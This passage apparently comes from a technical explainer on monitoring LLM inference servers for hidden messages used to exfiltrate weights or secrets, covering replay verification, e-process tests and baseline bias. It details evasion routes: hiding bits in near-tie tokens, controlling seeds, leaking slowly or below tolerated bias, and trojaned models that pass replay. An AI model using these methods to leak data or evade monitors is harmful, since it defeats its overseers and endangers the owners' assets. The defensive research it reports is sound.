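Here Δ is how far the served token's sum falls below the highest sum, s is the assumed size of the rounding noise in each sum, and Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The prescribed token has Δ = 0, so its score is ln ½, or −0.69, and scores fall as Δ grows.

The result depends heavily on s. In the three-word example with s = 1, "cold" scores −0.84 and "grey" scores −2.07. Both pass a threshold of −5, which at this s rejects only tokens that lost by more than about 3.5. With s = 0.1, "cold" scores −3.26 and still passes, but "grey" scores about −69 and fails. Rinberg and colleagues tried values of s from 0.001 to 1 and set the thresholds using honest traffic.

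The estimate is flawed at the extremes, where it gave the worst possible score to about 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens from the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers therefore added the token's rank in the model's original ordering, before the random numbers are applied. A token with an acceptable score is *safe*. A token with a low score is *suspicious* if it ranks near the top, and *dangerous* if it ranks below a cut-off such as eighth place. Most honestly sampled tokens rank in the top 16, so the rank helps to separate scoring errors from strange choices.

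### The verification server

In Rinberg and colleagues' design, the machine that passes messages between customers and the model logs every input, output and seed, along with the exact versions of the model and code. A separate verification server replays a random sample of these records, and a security team investigates large discrepancies. If 1% of responses carry a payload, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of containing at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has about the same chance of containing at least 100, though the monitor still has to recognise them.

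The design assumes that the attacker controls the inference server but can't touch the verification server or the log. The log must contain exactly the outputs that were sent, because an attacker who could record an honest answer while sending a different one would pass every check. The design also assumes that the attacker can't predict which records the monitor will sample, leak data through the verification server, or use a side channel such as message timing.

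The random numbers need protection too. An attacker who can choose the seed can send information through that choice, and every token will still match on replay. The paper allows outside customers to set the seed in one passage, but later rules this out and warns that the guarantees "degrade sharply" if the attacker can manipulate the randomness.

### How much can still get out

Replay with a tolerance for rounding leaves the attacker some freedom, but the monitor can measure it. At each position, the monitor lists the tokens that it would accept. If there is only one, the attacker has no choice to make and conveys nothing. With two he can convey at most one bit, and in general

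hidden bits ≤ Σ log₂ (number of accepted tokens at position t)

In the three-word example with a threshold of −5, the attacker's limit is one bit when s = 0.1 and 1.58 bits when s = 1. This limit holds however he encodes the payload, because he can't send more distinct messages than there are acceptable responses. The accompanying theorem also bounds false alarms, but only loosely. A threshold that made this bound useful to the monitor would allow the attacker the full capacity of the vocabulary. Rinberg and colleagues therefore had to measure false alarms by experiment.

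The paper proves tighter limits for a receiver who doesn't have the seed. In its experiments, rounding left the outcome open at about 2% of tokens. If each of these tokens has two options, the attacker can hide little more than 0.02 bits per token. Another theorem, meant to be stricter, gives 0.86 bits per token for the same values, so its printed formula probably contains a mistake.

The main experiment used 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, answers of up to 500 tokens, and four open models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, Rinberg and colleagues report that the method limits an attacker to less than 0.5% of the information he could otherwise send. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of one. The method did slightly worse with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

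The 200-fold figure assumes an attacker who could otherwise send any token at any position, or about 16 bits per token. Replay limits this attacker to 0.5% of that, or about 0.08 bits. But an attacker whose text has to look natural is already limited by the text's entropy. Karvonen and colleagues measured an average surprisal of about 0.39 bits per token in honest text from the same model. Replay lowers that limit only about fivefold, by a rough calculation that combines two papers with different prompts. The 0.08 bits is also a worst case, so a real attacker would probably achieve less.

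The paper gives two different false-alarm rates. The abstract puts the rate below 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions puts it at 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The text of the results section gives no rate. A caption in the appendix says the graphs show the percentage of honest tokens wrongly classed as dangerous, which makes 0.01% more likely but doesn't settle the matter. If errors were independent, a rate of 1% per token would put at least one false flag in over 99% of 500-token answers, compared with about 5% of them at a rate of 0.01%. Even the lower rate would give about five false flags across the 250 harmless Llama responses that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested, which fits their finding that an alarm on single dangerous tokens nearly always goes off on harmless traffic.

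A slowdown is a useful defence for model weights because the files are so large. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that capping all outgoing data might be enough to stop an attacker from stealing the weights. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues say that Anthropic has adopted such limits, but that inference servers now produce around a terabyte of tokens a day, which a company can't easily restrict. A slowdown gives less protection to small secrets, because even at 0.08 bits per token, a 256-bit encryption key would fit into seven answers of 500 tokens.

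### Averaging the gaps over many tokens

Rinberg and colleagues left pooling as an open problem because an attacker might hide a message in all of one customer's answers, the first token of many customers' answers, or every output from one chip. Karvonen and colleagues tested pooling, but mainly to check whether a provider runs its model as advertised. To compute their Token-DiFR score, they cap extreme values of the gap Δ and average it over many tokens.

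They generated answers to 2,000 prompts with each of three models, and used honest runs on different chips and software as the benign baseline. These are the AUROCs for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most difficult of the three:

| Tokens averaged | Wrong seed | Weights stored in 4 bits | Stored context in 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.871 | 0.707 | 0.593 | 0.505 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
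| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

In the paper's headline result, Token-DiFR detects 4-bit weights with an AUROC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. When the researchers counted only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%, the figure at 300 tokens fell to 0.977, so a monitor that needs false alarms to be rare will probably have to collect more tokens. The temperature change was hard to detect because honest runs on different chips varied so much, but a few thousand tokens were enough when the monitor used the same hardware and software as the provider.

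Replay can also detect changes that average surprisal misses. In one experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers altered the model and then adjusted its temperature until its average surprisal matched the original's. Detectors based on surprisal did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR remained accurate.

The choice between averaging scores and looking for extreme ones matters here too. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault in which, 1% of the time, the sampler chose at random between the two most likely tokens. Of their experiments, this is the closest to sparse hiding. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaging the gaps failed to detect the fault, but setting every gap below the 99.99th percentile to zero before averaging perfectly separated faulty batches from fault-free ones at 10,000 tokens.

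A related method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations and detects 4-bit weights from only two tokens. It needs no seed, but it doesn't check the sampling, so it can't detect a payload hidden in the choice of tokens. A dishonest server could produce any text, run the genuine model on that text and submit the correct record.

### What the attacker can see

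How well replay works against a deliberate attacker depends on whether he can see the seed. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues call an attacker *seed-blind* if he sees the model's probabilities but not the random numbers. He doesn't know which token the seed selects or by what margin, so some of his substitutions will replace a token selected by a wide margin, where honest mismatches are rare. The honest mismatch rate they measured was between 10% and 40% at the closest ties and below 0.1% at the widest margins.

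A *seed-aware* attacker can repeat the monitor's calculation and confine his changes to near-ties, where they look like rounding errors. He can hide less data this way, because there are few such positions. The running test built by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caught every simulated seed-blind attack but only some of the seed-aware ones. To keep attackers seed-blind, the owner has to generate the random numbers where a compromised server can't read them, and the researchers don't assume that the numbers would stay secret after a full takeover.

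### What replay can't detect

Replay tests whether a given model, prompt and seed produced a given text. A model trained to hide messages, like the one in *TrojanStego*, passes this test because the rerun reproduces the hidden message. Its mismatch rate is no higher than a harmless model's, so a better estimate of rounding noise would not help detect it.

Replaying with an older, trusted model wouldn't solve the problem either. Two versions of a model give different probabilities for many innocent reasons, and replay would flag all these differences as mismatches. The monitor would again be comparing a source with an imperfect reference and would need a benign baseline. But if outputs pass replay with the original model, and the log and the seed are sound, a payload larger than the capacity limit must have come from the model's own behaviour or from something in the prompt.

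Most outsiders can't use replay because they lack the prompt, the seed or the model's weights. For open models, a customer can ask for answers at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, so no seed is needed. Karvonen and colleagues checked five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B this way and found that three differed noticeably from their reference. Two of the three used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference. A cheating provider could also evade this check by behaving honestly only at temperature zero.

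## How can a stream be tested while it is still running?

The pooled tests described so far examine one finished batch, but a busy server keeps producing outputs. An owner who waits for 10,000 responses before testing gives an attacker that long to work undisturbed. Repeating the test after every new output and stopping at the first alarm would shorten the wait, but it would also greatly increase the false-alarm rate.

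### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

In the bell-curve example, the pooled score at any single moment exceeds 3.09 for one honest source in 1,000. But the score changes as outputs arrive, so every extra check is another chance for an honest source to exceed the threshold. For example, a test that flags a source more than 1.96 standard deviations from the expected score in either direction has a 5% false-alarm rate if it is run once. If the monitor repeats it after every output, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five checks, 25% after 20 and 42% after 200. The chance keeps rising, and Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who watches an ordinary p-value continuously is certain to eventually reject a true hypothesis.

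Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace this warning to 1940, when William Feller noticed the practice in studies of extra-sensory perception. Francis Anscombe later called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". It remains common. In one survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data.

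A monitor could divide the permitted false-alarm rate equally among the planned checks, as it does when it runs several pooling rules at once. With 1,000 checks and a total of 1%, each check would be allowed a rate of 1 in 100,000. This limit is stricter than necessary, because consecutive checks use almost the same data and so their false alarms mostly coincide. The monitor also can't divide the rate this way if the stream has no planned end, because the number of checks isn't fixed.

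### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald designed a test for data that arrive one at a time in the 1940s, the *sequential probability ratio test*. After each output, the monitor updates the total log-likelihood ratio L and compares it with two limits:

flag the source if L ≥ ln( (1 − β) / α )

clear the source if L ≤ ln( β / (1 − α) )

Here α is the false-alarm rate and β the miss rate. Between the limits, the monitor collects another output. (The formulas are slightly approximate, because L usually jumps a little past a limit instead of landing on it.)

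In the example where hiding shifts each score by 0.1 standard deviations, a batch test needed 1,910 outputs for 90% detection at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. With the same error rates, Wald's limits are 6.80 and −2.30. L rises by an average of 0.005 per output for a hiding source and falls by the same amount for an honest one. The test therefore needs about 1,180 outputs on average for a hiding source and about 460 for an honest one. These averages are below 1,910 because the evidence for many sources is clear early, so the test can stop sooner.

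On a server, a source that the monitor clears at response 460 can start hiding messages at response 461. The monitor can avoid this problem by dropping the lower limit and never clearing any source. The test is then a running likelihood ratio with one alarm threshold, which is the simplest example of an e-process.

### E-processes and Ville's inequality

An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence, M, that starts at 1 and never goes below zero. If the source is honest, its expected value is at most 1 at whatever moment the monitor decides to stop. The likelihood ratio qualifies because the average factor that one output of an honest source contributes is

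Σ P(x) · Q(x)/P(x) = Σ Q(x) = 1

Ramdas and colleagues explain this as a bet. A gambler starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets that the source is not honest. If the source is honest, the odds are fair or worse, so no strategy makes money on average. A large gain is therefore evidence that the source is not honest.

The guarantee comes from *Ville's inequality*. For an honest source,

probability that M ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

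For the proof, suppose that the monitor stops when M reaches 1/α or after n outputs, whichever comes first. Each factor averages at most 1 whatever happened before it, so a stopping rule based only on past outputs can't raise the expected value of M above 1. M is at least 1/α in the streams that raise an alarm and at least zero in the others, so its expected value is at least 1/α times the probability of an alarm. Since the expected value is also at most 1, the probability of an alarm is at most α. This is true for every n, and so for a stream that never ends.

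Checking constantly makes detection somewhat slower. In the same example, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 raises an alarm when M reaches 1,000, which takes about 1,390 outputs on average. After 1,910 outputs, it has caught about 81% of hiding sources, compared with 90% for a batch test run once at that point. The monitor can keep running, though, and eventually catches the rest.

These figures assume that the monitor knows the size of the shift. If it bets on a shift of 0.2 and the real one is 0.1, the logarithm of M has zero average growth, so the evidence doesn't build up reliably. A wrong bet reduces the growth of M but doesn't affect the false-alarm guarantee. The monitor can instead choose each bet using earlier outputs, or split its stake among K different bets and average the results. An average of e-processes is also an e-process, and it is never less than 1/K of the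 best one.

Two recent papers use e-processes to detect watermarks in text. In a Gumbel-max watermark, a secret key determines the sampler's random numbers, and anyone with the key can recompute them. For each printed token, the detector looks up Y, that token's random number on a scale from 0 to 1. Watermarked text favours tokens with high numbers, while in other text Y is equally likely to fall anywhere. Luo, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes*, multiply the evidence after each token by

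(1 − λ)(1 − Y)^(−λ)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. With λ = 0.5, a Y of 0.9 multiplies the evidence by 1.58 and a Y of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. The factor averages exactly 1 on text without the watermark, and the detector has to store only one running number.

Su, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, compared e-process detectors with tests designed for a fixed length of text. They ran 1,000 simulations and 500 repetitions with OPT-1.3B, a small open model. They report that the false-alarm rate of the fixed-length tests "quickly explodes" when the text is checked after every token, and that only the e-processes kept it under control. When the text was checked only once, some of the fixed-length tests detected more watermarks than the e-processes, though at some text lengths and temperatures the best e-process detected the most.

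In watermark detection, harmless text is unrelated to the watermark's random numbers, whereas in replay, an honest server's text follows the recorded ones. The behavior of harmless text is known exactly in watermark detection, but a monitor that replays requests has to measure it, because rounding sometimes changes a token.

### A running test for replayed responses

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built an e-process for this problem. It uses one yes-or-no observation per response instead of a score for every token, so it doesn't depend on how tokens within a response influence each other.

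At least one token differed on replay in 41% to 87% of harmless responses, so checking only for mismatches would be a poor test. The monitor therefore also uses the margin, the gap between the two largest sums in the sampler. It sets seven thresholds, the first at zero and the others at fixed percentiles of the margins in 125 harmless responses. Each threshold has its own event, which occurs if the response contains at least one mismatch whose margin reaches that threshold. In the earlier three-word example, the sums for "chilly" and "cold" were 0.25 apart. With the thresholds fitted to Llama-3.2-3B, a server that wrongly printed "cold" would trigger the events at 0, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.24, but not those at 0.47, 1.05 and 2.29.

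The monitor then counts how often each event occurs in another 125 harmless responses. A plain percentage could be too low by luck, so it uses the *Clopper–Pearson upper bound*, the highest event rate that is still reasonably compatible with the count. All seven bounds hold together with a probability of at least 99.5%. With so few responses they are quite loose. An event seen in 52 of the 125 gets a bound of about 56%, and even an event that never occurred gets one of 5.6%. With 1,000 calibration responses the latter would fall to 0.7%. Against an attacker who triggers that event in 20% of responses, the best bet would then need about 11 responses instead of 44 to reach an alarm threshold of 200. (This is arithmetic from the formula.)

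Write q for the bound, and let A be 1 if the event occurs in a response and 0 if it doesn't. After each response, the monitor multiplies the evidence for that event by

1 + λ(A − q)

The bet λ must be fixed before the response arrives. If the true harmless rate is at most q, the average factor is at most 1, as Ville's inequality requires. To choose λ, the monitor estimates the event rate r from earlier responses, adding half a count to each outcome so that the estimate can't start at an extreme, and computes

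λ = (r − q) / ( q(1 − q) )

It sets λ to zero if the estimate is below q, and caps it at 0.5/q so that no single response can cut the evidence by more than half. It then averages the evidence from the seven events and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. If the bounds are correct, Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm to 1/200, or 0.5%. Adding the 0.5% risk that they aren't raises the limit to 1% over an unlimited stream. The guarantee no longer applies if a change in the prompts or the serving software invalidates the bounds.

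### One update by hand

Suppose that the bound for an event is 0.05 and a hiding source triggers it in 20% of its responses. The best bet is

λ = (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 3.16

A response with the event multiplies the evidence by 1 + 3.16 × 0.95 = 4.0, and a response without it multiplies the evidence by 1 − 3.16 × 0.05 = 0.84. These factors are the likelihood ratios 0.20/0.05 and 0.80/0.95, so the best bet is equivalent to the likelihood-ratio test. For a source that triggers the event exactly 5% of the time, the average factor is 0.05 × 4.0 + 0.95 × 0.84 = 1, before rounding.

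For the hiding source, the logarithm of the evidence grows on average by

0.20 × ln 4.0 + 0.80 × ln 0.842 ≈ 0.14

per response. An alarm at 200 requires a total of ln 200, or 5.3, which takes about 38 responses. Luck matters a good deal over so few. Eight events among 38 responses bring the evidence to about 380, but seven bring it only to about 80.

The real monitor would be somewhat slower because it has to estimate the 20% rate from the stream. Also, if only one of the seven events is informative, that event's evidence has to reach 1,400 for the average to reach 200, which takes about 52 responses even with the best bet from the start.

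### What the experiment found

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested four open models on prompts from real chatbot conversations, with 250 test responses for each model and setting. From each set, they built 1,000 streams, each made of 250 responses drawn at random with repeats allowed.

The attacker without the seed chose among tokens with nearly equal probabilities under the model. The attacker with the seed looked for positions where the prescribed token scored only slightly higher than the runner-up, then sent the prescribed token for a 0 and the runner-up for a 1. Allowing slightly wider gaps gave this attacker more usable positions and a higher payload rate.

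| Model | No seed: median responses to alarm | Seed, lowest rate: streams caught | Seed, middle rate: streams caught | Seed, highest rate: streams caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% (0.0069 bits per token) | 45.9% (0.0182) | 100% (0.0357) |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 5.6% (0.0103) | 100% (0.0258) | 100% (0.0474) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% (0.0096) | 0% (0.0238) | 1.7% (0.0464) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% (0.0068) | 0% (0.0165) | 0% (0.0304) |

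The monitor caught the attacker without the seed in every stream, partly because he was hiding more. His payload rate was 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, roughly 3 to 18 times the rates of the attacker with the seed. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of knowing the seed from the effect of hiding less.

With the seed, detection depended heavily on the model. On the two mixture-of-experts models, OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, harmless mismatches were more common at wide margins. This raised the calibrated bounds, so the attacker's extra mismatches stayed below them. The test detected the attacker on Qwen3-32B at 0.0258 bits per token but never on Qwen3-30B-A3B at 0.0304.

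No harmless stream raised an alarm. With the responses in their original order, the evidence against a harmless source never rose above about 1.16, far below 200, which suggests that the loose bounds keep the real false-alarm rate well under 1%. But the 1,000 streams for each model are much weaker evidence than 1,000 separate tests would be, because they all reuse the same 250 responses. A typical stream contains about 158 of them, some more than once. If those 250 happened to give unusually little evidence of hidden messages, every stream would too. Support for the 1% limit therefore comes from the proof and its assumptions, while the experiment mainly shows that the order and selection of responses made no difference.

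The alarm on single dangerous tokens had gone off on nearly every harmless stream and missed the attacker without the seed. It was no more useful against the attacker with the seed, because it went off in 63% to 100% of his streams but at least as often in harmless ones. This is limited evidence against the rule of Rinberg and colleagues, since Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues added the step of stopping at the first dangerous token, and they acknowledge that it has no error guarantee for a stream. The rule did label the mismatches of the attacker without the seed as suspicious, so a calibrated running count of suspicious tokens might have caught him, but the experiment didn't include one.

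The same e-process could also use events that don't require replay, such as an output having a higher average surprisal than 95% of harmless outputs. The guarantee holds as long as the event is chosen in advance and its rate among harmless outputs stays below the bound. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues didn't try this, and the rate of such an event among harmless outputs would probably vary more with the prompts.

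### How much leaks before the alarm

A running test lets the owner estimate how much an attacker gets out before the alarm. For Qwen3-32B at 0.0258 bits per token, the median alarm came after 85 responses, and a response had about 447 tokens:

85 × 447 × 0.0258 ≈ 980 bits

An attacker who leaked 980 bits before the alarm would have about 120 bytes, or about one part in 8 billion of a one-terabyte model. Rinberg and colleagues also consider an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a small piece of the model from each. If each server leaked 980 bits before its own alarm, the attacker would have about 1.2 megabytes, which is still a negligible share of the weights.

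The same 980 bits would hold three 256-bit encryption keys, so the alarm comes too late to protect small secrets. The leak also continues after the alarm until someone stops the server.

An attacker can also send hidden data more slowly. On the same model at 0.0103 bits per token, he would send about 1,150 bits in 250 responses, and the monitor detected him in 5.6% of streams. On Qwen3-30B-A3B at 0.0304 bits per token, he would send about 2,100 bits in 250 responses, and the monitor raised no alarms. If he could keep up that second rate indefinitely on a service that sends a terabyte of text a day, with each token stored in 16 bits, he would need nearly a year and a half to steal a one-terabyte model. Rinberg and colleagues argue that a model stolen over months or years may be out of date by the time the theft is complete.

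These rates assume that the receiver also gets the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens at each position. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that Anthropic's main interface doesn't provide these probabilities and that Google has deprecated the option for its Gemini 3 models. Their decoder fails without them, but an attacker could use a slower code that works from the text alone.

### When a source starts hiding midway

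In these experiments, every attack began with the first response. A real server may run for months before someone compromises it, and a single e-process works poorly in this case because responses without hidden messages lower its value before the attack begins.

In the worked example, the bound is 0.05. If the honest source triggers the event in 2% of responses, a fixed bet of 3.16 shrinks the evidence by about 13% per response on average. After 1,000 honest responses, the evidence is practically zero. If the source then starts triggering the event in 20% of responses, the alarm would take about 1,040 more responses to go off.

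A monitor that adjusts its bets loses much less, because it stops betting once the estimated event rate falls below the bound. But that estimate covers the whole history of the stream, so it rises slowly when hiding begins. After 1,000 honest responses with 20 events, it takes about 200 responses carrying hidden data for the estimate to exceed 0.05 and betting to resume. After 10,000 honest responses at the same event rate, it takes about 2,000.

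*Change-point detection* is the study of how to notice that a stream has changed at an unknown moment. One solution is to start a new e-process before every response, so that one of them begins just as the hiding does. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, developed a general theory of such monitors. They can use either the largest of the separate e-processes or their sum, and the sum needs only one stored number:

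new total = (1 + old total) × factor for the latest response

The 1 is the stake of the newest e-process. With an honest source, the bets don't grow on average. Each response adds one stake, so the expected total when the monitor stops can't exceed the expected number of responses. If the alarm threshold is 200, the first false alarm therefore takes at least 200 responses on average. This is much weaker than Ville's guarantee, which would limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 0.5%. A busy server could send 200 responses in seconds, so the owner needs a far higher threshold, but the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the threshold.

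As a compromise, the monitor can keep the lifetime guarantee by dividing a single unit of stake among all possible starting points and adding up the resulting e-processes. For example, the e-process that starts at response j could get a share of 1/(j(j + 1)). These shares sum to 1, so Ville's inequality still applies, but e-processes that start later get smaller stakes and take longer to reach the threshold.

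The table gives the approximate detection delay for each kind of monitor if the source starts hiding messages after 1,000 responses without hidden messages. All the figures are calculated for the worked example, using the best fixed bet.

| Monitor | Hiding responses before the alarm | False-alarm guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| One e-process, threshold 200 | 1,040 | At most a 0.5% chance, ever |
| Stake divided among starting points, threshold 200 | 137 | At most a 0.5% chance, ever |
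| New full stake before every response, threshold 200 | 38 or fewer | First false alarm after at least 200 responses on average |
| New full stake before every response, threshold 1 million | 99 or fewer | First false alarm after at least 1 million responses on average |

The last of these is probably the most practical for a long-lived server. A lifetime guarantee is better suited to investigating one suspicious account, where a single accusation may have serious consequences and the monitor can start from the account's first post.

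The monitor also has to decide whether to keep updating its benign baseline. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, warn that adding incoming outputs to the baseline lets a change in the source contaminate it. Once the source starts hiding messages, outputs with hidden messages become part of the benign baseline. A fixed baseline avoids this, but any quirk in its sample then affects every comparison.

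Kuang and Xia calculate this effect exactly. Suppose that the monitor ranks each new score among n baseline scores, which gives n + 1 possible positions. If the source hasn't changed, the probability that output t lands in a given position is

(1 + number of earlier outputs in that position) / (n + t)

With 99 baseline scores, the first output from an honest source has a 1% chance of scoring above all of them. If three of the first 50 outputs have done so, the chance for the next one is 4/150, or 2.7%, because the baseline's highest score now looks lower than expected. An honest source may therefore keep producing high scores simply because the baseline is small, and the monitor has to allow for this. As a result, the size of the baseline limits the detection power of any method that makes no assumptions about the shape of the score distribution, however long the stream runs.

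*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with small baselines, but its guarantee is weaker and holds only approximately. Its monitor estimates from past outputs what has changed, then bets on that estimate with the next output. In the experiments, as few as 30 baseline examples were enough to keep the average time to a false alarm at the intended level. On three real datasets, including notes from an AI system that writes up medical consultations, the monitor detected changes faster than monitors designed for a fixed kind of change. That flexibility would be useful against an unknown hiding method, but the study tested ordinary data shifts, not hidden messages.

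## Why can a harmless source look guilty when its outputs are pooled?

Pooling magnifies any steady deviation from the benign baseline, whether or not a payload causes it. An unbiased detector would estimate an average payload of zero for images with no hidden message. In Ker's main 2006 experiment, on 14,000 greyscale photographs, the average was 0.00018 of capacity, which did little harm. When he tried other types at the end of his experiments, such as never-compressed colour images, the average could be 0.005 or more, enough to overwhelm any large pooled test with false alarms.

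A detector that overestimates every innocent image by 0.005 gives the same results as an unbiased detector on images that each carry 0.5% of their capacity, so no way of combining the estimates can tell the two cases apart. With the error curve that Ker considered typical, this bias would make about 667 of 1,000 innocent estimates positive instead of 500, an excess of 10.5 standard deviations in the sign test. The good image set's smaller bias would add only about six positives per thousand, but over 100,000 images it would add about 640, or four standard deviations, so even that set would eventually look guilty. Ker admits that he and others had ignored biases as small as 0.001 when they tested images one at a time.

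The same thing can happen with text. Suppose that a language model's honest outputs score 0.02 standard deviations above the baseline, and that the monitor flags a source at 3.09 standard errors, which should give a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the outputs are independent, simple arithmetic gives the real rate:

| Outputs pooled | Shift of the pooled mean | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
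| 1,000 | 0.6 standard errors | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 2.0 standard errors | 14% |
| 24,000 | 3.1 standard errors | 50% |
| 100,000 | 6.3 standard errors | 99.9% |

A bias in the other direction is just as harmful, because it cancels part of a real payload's effect and lets a guilty source go undetected.

### Ordinary changes that shift the scores

Small shifts like this have many innocent causes. The most common is probably a change in what users ask. In the earlier example, open-ended answers averaged 3 bits of surprisal per token and factual ones averaged 0.5. If the share of open-ended prompts rose from 50% to 52%, the raw average would increase by 0.05 bits, as much as it did with the payload. Subtracting the expected surprisal removes this effect, but only to the extent that the reference model predicts the source equally well on both kinds of prompt.

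A small change in temperature can also make a harmless source look guilty. At temperature 1.1 instead of 1, the model in the cold-or-chilly example writes "chilly" 22.1% of the time instead of 20%. Over 10,000 such choices, that is about 210 extra uses of "chilly", or 5.2 standard deviations.

An operator may also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. An instruction to answer more formally affects nearly every output, so it looks like dense hiding. An instruction that applies only to medical questions strongly affects a few outputs, so it looks like sparse hiding. Fine-tuning or a new model version can have either effect, and the change usually lasts until the next update.

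Replay is less sensitive to changes in the prompts, but it is sensitive to the serving stack, the chips and software that run the model. Karvonen and colleagues found that 97% of tokens matched on a different type of chip. At that rate, if an owner calibrated on identical equipment and then moved some traffic to another type of chip, a 500-token answer from that chip would contain about 15 mismatches. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore treat harmless noise as a property of both the model and its serving stack, and recommend calibrating each deployment separately.

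### Outputs that are not independent

Even with a perfect baseline, the monitor can underestimate how much a harmless source's average score varies, because the pooled formulas are meant for independent outputs. Outputs from one conversation share a subject, a user and often a style, so if one scores high for harmless reasons, the others probably will too.

Suppose that a monitor has 10,000 outputs in groups of 100, and that any two outputs in the same group have a correlation of 0.05. (This value is invented. The real one depends on the score and the traffic, so the monitor has to measure it.) For groups of *m* outputs with correlation ρ, the variance of the pooled mean is larger than it would be for independent outputs by the factor

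1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. It is this large, even though the correlation is only 0.05, because each output is correlated with the 99 others in its group. Dividing 10,000 by 5.95 gives the *effective sample size*, about 1,700, which is the number of independent outputs that would give an equally precise average.

The standard error is √5.95, or about 2.4, times as large as the monitor calculates. A threshold meant to give a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore gives about 10%, which is 100 times the intended rate. The factor is larger for stricter thresholds, and one meant to give 1 in 100,000 gives about 4%, or 4,000 times the intended rate.

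Longer conversations help little. With 100 groups and a within-group correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size cannot exceed 100/0.05, or 2,000, however many outputs each group contains. If the same 10,000 outputs came from 1,000 conversations of ten outputs each, the effective sample size would be about 6,900. Unequal groups reduce the effective sample size further. If a single automated job produced 2,000 of the outputs, with the same correlation among them, and the other 8,000 were independent, a plain average would be only as precise as one from about 480 independent outputs.

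The running test for replayed responses avoids this problem between tokens within a response, but not between responses. Its proof requires that a harmless response's chance of triggering an event stays within the calibrated bound, given everything that came before. If the bound is 6% but a conversation about an obscure subject triggers the event in 30% of its harmless responses, then after the first few events, further ones are more likely. The bound no longer holds for the next response, so the evidence can grow even though nothing is hidden.

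Dependence between outputs makes a harmless source's average vary more widely around the baseline, but adding outputs from new, unrelated conversations still brings the average closer to it. Bias needs a different remedy, because a biased average settles on the wrong value however varied the conversations are.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy for bias is a set of matched controls. The monitor runs a clean copy of the model on the same prompts, with the same settings and serving stack, and compares the two sets of scores. This cancels the effect of the prompts, but it requires a clean copy and roughly one extra generation for each output under test. The monitor also needs many controls. With 1,000 independent control outputs, the baseline's mean has a standard error of 0.032 standard deviations, which is more than the bias of 0.02 in the example. A monitor that treated this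 mean as exact and pooled 10,000 outputs would have a false-alarm rate of about 18% instead of 0.1%. If it allowed for the uncertainty, a payload that shifts every score by 0.1 standard deviations would produce a shift of at most 3.2 standard errors, so the chance of detection would not rise much above 50% however many outputs the monitor pooled. These figures assume that the controls use different prompts from the source. Using the same prompts makes the comparison more precise, to the extent that the prompts cause the variation in scores.

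A less demanding approach is to keep a separate baseline for each type of prompt, so that the monitor compares poems with poems and code with code. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues describe a companion paper that does something similar for single tokens by equalising the false-alarm rate across levels of entropy. But the guarantee for their running test is an average over all prompts. It can hold even if some prompts trigger an event more often than the bound allows, as long as the overall mix of prompts stays the same. A user who chooses prompts in response to earlier answers can break this condition, and the researchers say that such cases may need calibration by prompt type.

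Splitting the calibration data by type of prompt loosens every bound. If the running test's 125 calibration responses were divided among five types, 35 bounds would have to hold at once instead of seven, and the bound for an event that never occurred would rise from 5.6% to about 30%. A sender whose accomplice can submit prompts would also choose the type with the loosest baseline.

The monitor can instead accept some remaining bias and test only for deviations above a tolerated size. Ker suggested this for images, where the monitor would decide how large a bias could plausibly occur in natural pictures and subtract it before judging. If the monitor tolerates a shift of 0.05 and the payload causes a shift of 0.1, only the excess of 0.05 counts as evidence. A 50% chance of detection then requires about 3,820 outputs instead of 955. A sender who keeps the shift below 0.05 is safe from this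 test however many outputs he sends, and Ker acknowledges that small payloads become impossible to detect.

He also suggested letting the likelihood-ratio test estimate the bias from the batch itself. The test would then look for a cluster of high scores separate from the main group, wherever that group lay. It could still detect a sender who fills a few objects, but it would treat dense hiding as bias and miss it. For text, this might suit a monitor who trusts the shape of the benign baseline more than its average.

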